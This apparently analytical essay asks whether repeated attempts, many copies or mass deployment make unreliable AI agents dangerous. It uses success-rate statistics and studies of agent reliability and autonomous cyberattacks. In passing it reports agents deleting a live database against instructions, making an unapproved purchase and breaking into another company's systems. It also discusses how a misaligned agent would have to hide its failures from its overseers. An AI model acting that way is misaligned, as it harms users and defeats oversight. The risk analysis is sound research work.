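# Whether many copies, repeated attempts or mass deployment can make unreliable AI agents dangerous

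## The argument from unreliability and the reply from numbers

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task. An agent asked to repair a piece of software or settle a customer's complaint plans, acts, checks the result and acts again until it finishes or gives up. The underlying model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and computers can run many copies, called instances, from the same file at once. An instance works in sessions, each of which lasts from the first input to the end of the work and has its own working memory. Most models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one session to the next unless something outside them, such as a saved file, stores it. An attempt is one try at a whole task, and the success rate is the probability that an attempt at a given task succeeds.

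Safety researchers worry about misaligned agents, which pursue aims that neither their developers nor their users intended, and misused agents, which help their users do harm. One objection to both worries is that agents still fail at many long tasks, and an agent that cannot finish a long piece of honest work is unlikely to finish a long piece of sabotage. The usual reply is that an agent that mostly fails still succeeds occasionally, and that even occasional successes make agents dangerous given enough copies, attempts or users. This reply holds only under some conditions.

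### Why unreliability might limit the danger

Seriously harmful projects tend to take many steps. To steal money from a bank through its computers, an agent would have to find a way in, gain wider access, move from machine to machine, transfer the money and hide the trail, and a mistake at any stage may end the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Errors also leave traces, such as records of failed logins, which defenders can use to tighten security. Each failure may therefore also lower the next attempt's chance of success, which strengthens the objection.

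The fullest version of the argument is in *The bullseye framework*, a GPT-4-era essay by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Because all complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, titotal argues, the default assumption should be that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) will have flaws too. Training removes the flaws that hurt a system's performance on the tasks it is trained for and leaves the others, much as Bobby Fischer could believe conspiracy theories without playing worse chess. AIs are not trained to take over the world, so the flaws that would hinder a takeover would remain. Nor could the AI overcome them by reasoning alone, since some steps in any takeover plan are impossible to calculate in advance and require trial and error, which takes time and which people can detect. A failed attempt then serves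 as a warning shot, after which governments and companies tighten monitoring, safety research gets more funding, and the next attempt is harder.

One reader commented on the essay that companies do want agents that can plan strategically, persuade people, run large organisations and understand computer security, which together cover much of what a takeover would need. Another objected that a world that survives one flawed AI will go on to build a more capable one. titotal replied that the path matters, because defences may improve faster than attackers do. This reply depends on how fast each improves, which the essay doesn't measure. The essay is also about conquering the world, and many lesser harms would take fewer steps.

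Poor odds might also discourage an agent from trying at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats "going rogue" (seeking power in problematic and unintended ways) as a choice between the agent's best rogue option and its best alternative. The choice depends on the chance of success, the value of the prize, any aversion to the steps along the way, how bad failure would be and how satisfactory the honest alternative is. He compares the agent to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with an even chance of getting away with it. If she likes her job and fears prison, she stays honest. On this account, low odds deter an agent only if failure is worse, by its own standards, than behaving well. They don't deter an agent that never weighs them, and they will hardly deter a human misuser who risks little if a run fails.

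The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second review by an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, has evidence for both sides. The panel concluded that agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make loss of control real, but that the periods over which they can do so are "lengthening rapidly", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the panel as saying that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. In the research the panel reviewed, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state and failed to recover from simple errors. The same systems could already help a human attacker at several stages, such as finding weak points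 or writing malicious code.

These findings date from the start of 2026, about five months before agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel's phrase "cannot reliably" is also weaker than "cannot". An agent that completes a long attack one time in 500 still fits the panel's description, and the reply from numbers is about such agents.

The panel also counted unreliability as a danger in its own right. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, no combination of current methods eliminates failures, and agents may make the problem worse because people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. An unreliable agent may be bad at breaking into systems and still damage the database it is supposed to maintain.

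### How unreliable agents are

One way to measure this is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses horizons at both 50% and 80%, and the choice of success rate makes a large difference. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of work and completes ten-hour tasks half the time. Its 80% horizon would be a little over three hours, and its 99% horizon about nine minutes. It would complete a twenty-hour task one time in four and a hundred-hour task about one time in a thousand.

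Real agents do not fail at such a steady rate, because they can recover from some errors and have no chance at some tasks. The figures therefore only illustrate how the same agent can look weak or strong depending on the success rate a reader has in mind. Estimates of very long horizons are also less reliable than those of short ones, because a test can measure a horizon accurately only if it contains enough tasks of about that length. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), says that agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

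A time horizon reflects how often an agent succeeds but not how it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure how agents fail. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers who want refunds or changed bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found mistakes in the other 24.

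They borrowed their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and divided it into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when given the same task again, so they ran every task five times. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. To test this, they reworded the instructions five ways, renamed fields in the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results, so they asked it after each task how sure it was. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks the rules of the task and how bad the consequences are, as judged by another AI model. They left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

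Accuracy rose much more than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents solves 16.7% of the tasks and the most accurate solves 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. Newer models were slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

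Some of that lag comes from the scale. Most agents handle broken tools well, which raises even a weak agent's score and leaves little room to improve. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 drops from 0.31 for the least reliable agent to 0.13 for the most reliable. That is a drop of more than half, though still proportionally smaller than the drop in failed tasks, from 83% to 20%.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy, and that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They do not expect progress to follow that line, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. In their view, high-stakes autonomous work requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before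 unreliability stops mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

All of this concerns whether businesses can depend on agents. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent's goals are the right ones. The reply from numbers is an objection to the further inference that agents that are hard to deploy are also hard to do harm with. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs nearly every run to go right, whereas a thief may need only one successful run.

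The researchers scored consistency on each task by doubling the observed success rate, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, the fifth-highest result, because it fails so consistently. With five runs per task, the highest score, 0.87, implies mixed outcomes on between a seventh and a fifth of the tasks, meaning that the agent can do them but sometimes fails. The lowest score, 0.55, implies mixed outcomes on roughly half to 70% of the tasks.

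Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. All-k reliability, or pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. Princeton researchers found a substantial gap between the two for every model. This gap is a defect for a customer, but anyone who can discard the failed runs can take advantage of it.

Five runs are too few to reveal rare successes, though. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in twenty will fail five times in a row about 77% of the time and look consistent. The researchers also set the randomness in the models' word choice to zero where the providers allowed it, whereas someone looking for one lucky run would probably increase it. The study therefore measures ordinary unreliability fairly well but is only weak evidence of what thousands of deliberately varied attempts would do.

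### Three routes from many failures to one success

People who give the reply from numbers often run together three different ways in which numbers might help.

An operator can run many instances on the same task at once. This is fast and gives defenders little time to learn from early failures before later attempts arrive. But the instances cannot learn from each other's mistakes unless they can communicate, and if they all run the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

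An operator, or an agent left running, can also retry the same task. Later attempts can benefit from carry-over, which is anything useful left by an earlier session, such as notes, a stolen password or a record of which entry points are blocked. But defenders can also use the time between attempts.

Wide deployment can lead to harm even if nobody attempts it. Millions of people use an agent for ordinary purposes, each in slightly different circumstances, and some of those circumstances trigger unusual behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without its user's approval. Even the agent that best keeps to the rules on the tracker breaks one in about 1% of tasks, which would mean about 10,000 violations in a million tasks. Most would be small, such as a wrong refund,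 and the rate on τ-bench and GAIA may not hold elsewhere.

The available routes depend a good deal on whether the agent is misaligned or misused. Someone misusing an agent can start a hundred instances, read what they produce, keep the one good result and start again the next day. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person checks the output before it takes effect. A criminal can also have an agent do the work and check the output before using it.

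A misaligned agent has no such helper, so it has to judge its own work. It must also hide its failures from the people who run it as well as from its victims. If its plan outlasts a session, it needs a way to pass the plan on. Carlsmith's preconditions for going rogue include that the agent later behaves coherently enough to carry out the plan, and that it cares about consequences far enough ahead for the power it seeks to be useful. Unreliability therefore holds back a misaligned agent more than it holds back a criminal with the same model.

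### What the reply needs

The reply depends on four conditions, one of which is that the failures must not all be shared. If a thousand instances fail because of the same gap in their training or the same false belief about the target, more attempts will not help. Failures are correlated when a common cause makes them tend to occur together. Instances of one model share all their weights, so their failures should be somewhat correlated. The mixed outcomes at Princeton show that the correlation is not total, at least on everyday tasks.

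Something must also tell the rare success from the failures. This selector can be a person, a program, the agent itself or the response of the world, as when a guessed password opens an account. Agents are not very good selectors. Researchers at Princeton measured how often an agent reported more confidence in a task it got right than in one it got wrong. Agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. Wide deployment can sometimes cause harm without a selector, since a deleted database is gone whether or not anyone identifies the session that deleted it.

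Making many attempts also works only if the failures don't prevent later ones. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem wastes a little computing time, but a clumsy break-in can make the attacker lose the way in. In one scenario in *The bullseye framework*, each new AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over the world. So many of the others rebel and lose that people ban the technology or make it safe before an AI capable of taking over arrives.

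Sometimes one success is enough, as when an agent finds a working password. A longer project needs many successes in the right order, and these may occur in different sessions that share no information. If a thousand sessions each complete a different part of a plan, the plan has not been carried out unless something combines the parts.

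## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

### The arithmetic of independent attempts

The reply from numbers is easiest to calculate when an agent makes k attempts at the same task, every attempt has the same success rate p, and no attempt affects another. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so the probability of at least one success is

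1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, ten attempts give it a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 69 give it an even chance, 100 give it about 63%, and 459 give it 99%. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but some batches of 100 contain two or three and about 37% contain none.

Other small success rates follow the same pattern. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 4.6/p give a 99% chance. An agent that completes a long attack one time in 500 would therefore need roughly 2,300 attempts for a 99% chance of completing it at least once. At one time in a million it would need 4.6 million, and if the success rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. The success rate can fall quickly as tasks get longer. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step needs about 150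 attempts for a 63% chance of completing a 500-step task, and about 23,000 for a 1,000-step task.

### One success or an unbroken run

For a single task, pass@k (at least one success) is the formula above, while pass^k (success every time) is p^k.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 3%. A thief who has the agent try five times to get into the same account needs only one try to work, so his chance of success is 97%. A shop that has it process five identical refunds needs all five to go right, and the chance of that is 3%.

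If the developers raise the agent's success rate to 90%, the shop's chance of five correct refunds rises from 3% to 59%. The thief's chance rises from 97% to 99.999%, which makes no practical difference to him. When a very weak agent improves from 1% to 2%, only the thief benefits. The agent is still useless to the shop, but the thief now needs 228 attempts instead of 459 for a 99% chance of success.

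### Coverage in practice

Much of the later work on coverage builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which examines how many more problems a language model would solve if it could try each one thousands of times. The title alludes to the idea that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text.

They used five sets of problems. Two contained mathematics questions in ordinary language, and a third contained mathematics in a formal language that a computer program can check. The fourth, CodeContests, came from programming competitions. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, contains real software problems that people reported on GitHub, and a model solves one by editing the code so that the project's own tests pass. On the first four sets, two models from Meta's Llama 3 family produced 10,000 independent answers to each problem. The SWE-bench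 Lite problems were too long for those models, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, gave it tools for finding and editing files, and allowed it 250 attempts at each problem. Each of these attempts was a session of many steps, which makes SWE-bench Lite the closest of the five to an agent's work.

DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt per problem. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% with one attempt for $51. Gemma-2B, a very small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

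Some of these successes may be spurious. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results when the researchers reran them on the same code. An inadequate fix could therefore sometimes pass by luck, which becomes more likely over 250 attempts. Brown and colleagues removed those problems and found similar results. Coverage also matches the success rate in practice only if the correct attempt can always be identified, which is easy when a program can check the answer and much harder when it cannot.

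Whether repetition helps can depend on the kind of problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the harder mathematics questions with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Yet no model in the Pythia family solved any of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suggest this may be because the models' training included less code. A model can therefore be too weak at one kind of task for even a very large number of attempts to help, though 10,000 failures on a problem are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.03%.

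### Why the average misleads

These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula seems to predict. If DeepSeek's model had a 15.9% chance of solving each SWE-bench Lite problem on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of the problems rather than 29.6%, and 250 attempts would have solved practically all. If Gemma-2B had a 0.02% chance per attempt on each CodeContests problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% rather than 7.1%.

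Some problems are easy for a model and others are nearly impossible, so it is a mistake to put an average success rate into a formula for a single task. Extra attempts on the easy problems soon add nothing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this variation affects the average. They used Brown and colleagues' results for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and results for 159 harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaking, in which people word a harmful request in many different ways until an AI model complies.

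For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially, as the formula requires, with each extra attempt reducing it by the same fraction. The average across all problems or requests fell much more slowly, in most cases as a power law. Under a power law, each halving of the average requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor. If the first halving takes ten times as many attempts, the next takes ten times as many again.

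Suppose an agent has a success rate of 50% on one problem, 1% on a second and 0.01% on a third.

| Attempts at each problem | Easy (50%) | Hard (1%) | Very hard (0.01%) | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each column for a single problem follows the formula exactly. The average rises by 15 to 20 points with each tenfold increase in attempts, because by the time the agent is almost certain to have solved one problem, it is starting to make progress on the next. Brown and colleagues found a similarly steady rise with several models. If all three problems had the average success rate of 17%, coverage would reach about 84% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 100.

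With only three problems, the average failure rate cannot follow a power law indefinitely. Once the agent has made enough attempts to have a good chance of solving the hardest one, the failure rate falls exponentially. A lasting power law needs a supply of ever harder problems, and Schaeffer and colleagues proved how large that supply must be. If the share of problems with a success rate close to p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is near zero, then the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b) when the number of attempts, k, is large. They also proved that, under mild conditions, such a power law occurs only if the success rates are distributed in this way near zero.

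The simplest case is a set of problems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that b is 1. After k attempts at each, the share still unsolved is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 leave 1%. If more problems have success rates near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly. When b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of unsolved problems.

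One model in the jailbreaking study, Meta's small Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law. Repeated attempts alone got it to comply with every harmful request within the study's limit on attempts. No request had a success rate per attempt close enough to zero to keep the average failure rate high, so that rate fell faster than any power law.

An attacker who wants to get into one particular bank depends on the agent's success rate at that bank, which may be far below its average on a set of tests. If that rate is one in a million, a good average doesn't help him. An attacker willing to accept any bank can try each a few times and move on, and will do much better with the same agent.

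People who test models for dangerous abilities have trouble measuring such low rates. If an agent fails 100 times, its success rate might be one in 1,000 or one in a million, and the difference matters when agents make many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a curve to the success rates that testers can measure to predict coverage for many more attempts. In their tests, this needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computing than the usual method for the same accuracy. The prediction still depends on the curve having the right shape near zero, where testers have seen no successes.

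### More attempts or longer ones

Brown and colleagues counted attempts, but an attempt has no fixed length. An operator with a given budget can spend it on one long run or several short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They measured length in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

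At the largest budgets, the ten short runs did better on average than the single run in all five sets of tasks. They raised the score from 50% to 78% on medical questions and from 42% to 61% on a set of difficult academic questions. The gains were much smaller on tasks in which an agent works with files and tools over many steps, with scores rising from 66% to 72% on command-line tasks, from 67% to 70% on repairing software, and from about 63% to 65% on research-level mathematics. The ten runs scored higher than the single run on the software tasks only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. Runs that end before the agent has understood the code add very little, even when there are many of them.

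Newer models gained less than older ones when McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget across several runs. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the set contained only twelve problems. These results don't show that extra attempts have stopped being useful, because each added run made the others shorter. Brown and colleagues gave every attempt a full budget, and an attacker with ten times the money could make ten long attempts.

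The newer models also had less to gain from repeated attempts because they failed less often. A task counted as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach in every area tested, including computer security, and solved those tasks more consistently in every area except medicine. Both pass@k and pass^k therefore tended to rise. The argument that many attempts can make up for unreliability matters most for tasks that an agent rarely solves, and tasks are moving out of that group as models improve.

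Within a single run, the agents could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right. On the software-repair tasks, they made 90% of their total gain within three or four submissions. Among the runs that received this feedback but never solved the task, about 99% ended because the agent kept submitting effectively the same answer. Treating the 999 permitted submissions as independent attempts would therefore greatly overstate the agent's chances of success.

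### A simulated attack on a company's network

The clearest published test of repeated attempts at a long attack is AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI, reported one success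 in ten attempts for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By then the best models had finished in six and seven of ten attempts.

If the attempts were independent and these proportions were the true success rates, the stronger models would almost always succeed at least once in ten new attempts. The table also gives a 95% confidence interval for each result, which is the range of success rates reasonably compatible with it.

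| Model | Successes in ten attempts | Chance of at least one success in ten more | Plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 97% | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 99.99% | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 65% | 0.3% to 45% |

The ranges are wide because they are based on only ten attempts. At the bottom of its range, the first version of Mythos Preview would have an even chance of success in ten more attempts. For Kimi K3, the chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.7%. Two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three successes to six does not by itself show that the newer version is better. The newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the first version never finished it, and this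 is better evidence of improvement. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two successes in ten attempts, and AISI later reported three. The extra success raises the predicted chance for ten attempts from 89% to 97%.

More runs on the same network would narrow these ranges, but an attacker still wouldn't know how an agent would do on other networks. Suppose an agent can always take over 30% of companies' networks and can never take over the other 70%. On a network chosen at random, one attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts on that network succeeds is also 30%, not the 97% it would be if the attempts were independent. The results rule out this extreme only for "The Last Ones", where the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

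Real networks may also be much harder. UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulation was deliberately built with a route to the end, so every attempt has some chance of finding one. It has no defenders, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms, whereas alarms on a real network could spoil later attempts. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the public versions of the American models. The test may understate the danger in one respect, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit.

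It is hard to predict whether more attempts would help weaker models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls happen because a model lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long operation going. A later attempt may get past the stall if GLM-5.2 loses track of the operation at random, but even a thousand attempts may fail if it doesn't know how to do the next step.

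## Why copies of one model tend to fail together

The formula for independent attempts applies only if one attempt's failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Copies of one model often don't meet that condition because they share many of the same weaknesses.

### What copies have in common

Every copy runs on the same weights, so they all lack whatever the model failed to learn in training. If breaking into a factory's control system requires knowing an obscure protocol that wasn't in the training data, a thousand copies will fail unless one of them can look it up. The copies can also share false beliefs. If the model learned the wrong command for a piece of equipment, it is likely to type that command in session after session.

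Operators usually give every copy the same prompt and tools, so a wrong address in the prompt or a tool that cuts off long outputs hampers all the copies at once. Copies that work in the same environment can also form the same false belief, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Less visibly, separate requests may share stored results, a snapshot of retrieved documents or a route through the provider's servers, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026).

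### Bad luck and fixed gaps

Copies still don't behave identically, because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. Two instances given the same task may diverge after a few words, and one may finish while the other makes a mistake. Retrying can fix that kind of failure, but if the model, prompt and tools stay the same, it can't fix a persistent gap such as missing knowledge.

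*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines failures that a retry can fix, using tasks on which the same model succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. The researchers measured how closely each run kept to a standard sequence of tool calls. They found no statistically clear difference between successful and failed runs when these were a tenth, a quarter or half complete, but a difference appeared later. On tasks like these, the agent has not failed from the start, and a fresh attempt has a fair chance of success. However, selecting tasks with mixed outcomes excludes every task the agent could never do.

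It is hard to tell from a few runs whether a model failed by chance or has a fixed gap in its abilities. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, three times each. When a model left out a step, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs between 44% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, which suggests chance. When it missed a goal or broke a safety rule, it did so again in at least one of the other two runs between 56% and 88% of the time, which suggests a fixed gap. The researchers warn that chance could also explain these repeated failures. A model that fails an item at random a third of the time would repeat the failure in 56% of cases, and one that fails it two-thirds of the time would do so in 89%.

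### A 1% success rate and 1,000 attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds 1% of the time on average and makes 1,000 attempts at one task. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996%. At the other extreme, all the attempts succeed or fail together, as they would if success depended only on whether the model knows a particular fact. The chance of any success is then only 1%.

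Most real cases probably lie in between. An attacker may know that the agent succeeds 1% of the time across many targets but not know its success rate on this one. That uncertainty can be represented by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). Beta(0.1, 9.9) therefore has an average of 1%, but the success rate is below 0.1% on about two-thirds of targets and above 10% on about one in 40.

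The first attempt fails with probability 9.9/10. That failure makes the target a little more likely to be a hard one, so the second attempt fails with probability 10.9/11, the third with probability 11.9/12, and so on. Multiplying the first 1,000 of these fractions gives a 63% chance that every attempt fails, which leaves a 37% chance of at least one success. After 1,000 failures in a row, the next attempt has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

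| How the 1,000 attempts are related | Average number of successes | At least one success | At least 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 10 | 99.996% | almost 0% |
| Same unknown success rate, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10 | 37% | 2.5% |
| One shared fate | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Every row averages ten successes, but correlation concentrates them in fewer batches. This makes at least one success less likely and many simultaneous successes more likely. Correlation therefore hinders a thief who needs to get in only once, but helps someone who needs a hundred copies to succeed at the same moment. It also raises the risk from a flaw that can do serious damage only if it affects many copies at once.

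A small correlation is enough to do this. In the Beta example, the correlation between two attempts is only 0.09, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always end the same way. A 50% chance of at least one success still takes about 9,700 attempts, compared with 69 if the attempts were unrelated, and a million attempts raise the chance to only 69%. The chance that every attempt fails follows the kind of power law that Schaeffer and colleagues described, with b equal to 0.1 in their formula, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

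The attempts in this example don't influence one another. If the attacker knew the success rate on his target, he could use the ordinary formula. The attempts are correlated because he doesn't know whether his target is easy or nearly impossible, and the chance of success on every attempt depends on which it is.

### Tests of independence in agent runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) offers a way to check for such hidden common causes. Testers use the average success rate to predict how often all k runs would succeed, and how often at least one would, if the runs were independent. If the runs share a condition that varies, such as the prompt template, the state of a cache or the difficulty of the task, the chance that all k succeed is at least as high as predicted, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than predicted. If the results differ greatly from these predictions,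 testers should not treat the runs as independent.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gives an example of such a gap. Agents played three games from each of 119 positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In one setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of the time.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | If every attempt had an independent 22.1% chance | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in two attempts | 39% | 33.1% |
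| At least one success in three attempts | 53% | 38.7% |
| Three successes in three attempts | 1.1% | 5.9% |

Because the attempts were correlated, extra attempts helped less than they would have if independent, and the agent succeeded on every attempt five times as often. The correlation between two attempts was about 0.36, four times that in the Beta example. Luck still mattered a great deal, since the agent won sometimes but not always from about a third of the positions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a large gap like this between pass@k and pass^k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration.

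Much of the xiangqi correlation presumably exists because some positions are harder than others, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of a shared prompt or server. Ordinary precautions don't fully rule out these shared causes. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, gave each of 576 planning runs a fresh context and shuffled their order, but it cautions that this does not establish that the provider sampled the answers independently.

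Testers who treat related attempts as independent will be too sure of their results. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* warns that 2,000 related responses may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. With the correlation in the Beta example, 2,000 attempts at one target would measure the agent's average success rate across targets only about as well as 11 independent attempts would.

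### Errors that copies repeat

The most direct evidence about copies of one model comes from *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), by Tan, Sun and colleagues. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions. Whenever a model's most likely answer was wrong, they asked it the same question 15 more times with some randomness switched on. If all 15 answers meant the same as the first, they called the error self-consistent.

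On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models grow, repetition therefore fails to correct a larger share of their remaining errors. Copies that agree may also share a mistake. Methods that flag an answer as doubtful when repeated answers disagree did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes did worse.

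Fifteen identical wrong answers don't prove that the model can never get the question right. A model that is right 18% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong 15 times in a row. The test also used short factual questions, and the models couldn't search the web or read error messages, which can help an agent discover a mistake.

Models seem to fail in more varied ways when they work for longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues split the errors of several 2025 models into bias and variance, generally using at least 30 samples per question. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance. On both multiple-choice questions and software repair, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer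 the models reasoned and the more actions they took.

Variance is the part of the error that a retry might avoid. When the researchers averaged many answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If failures on long tasks mostly vary from one attempt to the next, retries may help more on those tasks than Tan and colleagues' results suggest.

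Varied failures don't necessarily mean that a model is close to succeeding, though. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by always picking one of the three wrong options at random. By one of the measures that Hägele and colleagues used, a third of its error is variance, yet it will never answer correctly, however many times it retries. An agent may likewise fail in many different ways at a step it doesn't understand.

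Critics have mainly attacked the study's conclusions about misalignment. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the researchers call the variance share "incoherence" and then switch between that technical meaning and the everyday one. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. RobertM's point also matters for retries, because the variance share doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that almost never errs can have the same share as one that almost always does. In their blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues distinguish the make-up of errors from their frequency, and describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its variance share as inconsistent.

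### Errors that different models share

An operator might try to get around a model's fixed gaps by switching to another model. This works only to the extent that the two models have different gaps.

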